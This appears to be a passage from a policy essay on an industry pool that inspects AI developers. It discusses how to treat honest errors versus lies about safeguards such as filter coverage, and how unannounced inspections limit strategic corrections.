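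A pool should also distinguish lies from errors. Before Anthropic discovered the gap in its filters, an employee might sincerely have told an inspector that the filters covered all of the company's traffic. If that mistake had carried a $1 billion fine, the company would have had good reason to keep quiet about the gap. A pool could waive the fine for any member that corrects a false statement before inspectors ask about it, while still charging the usual surcharge for the weak safeguard. Some developers would abuse this by lying, then correcting themselves when an inspection seemed likely to expose them. The correction would be harder to time if they didn't know when inspectors were coming or what they would examine.
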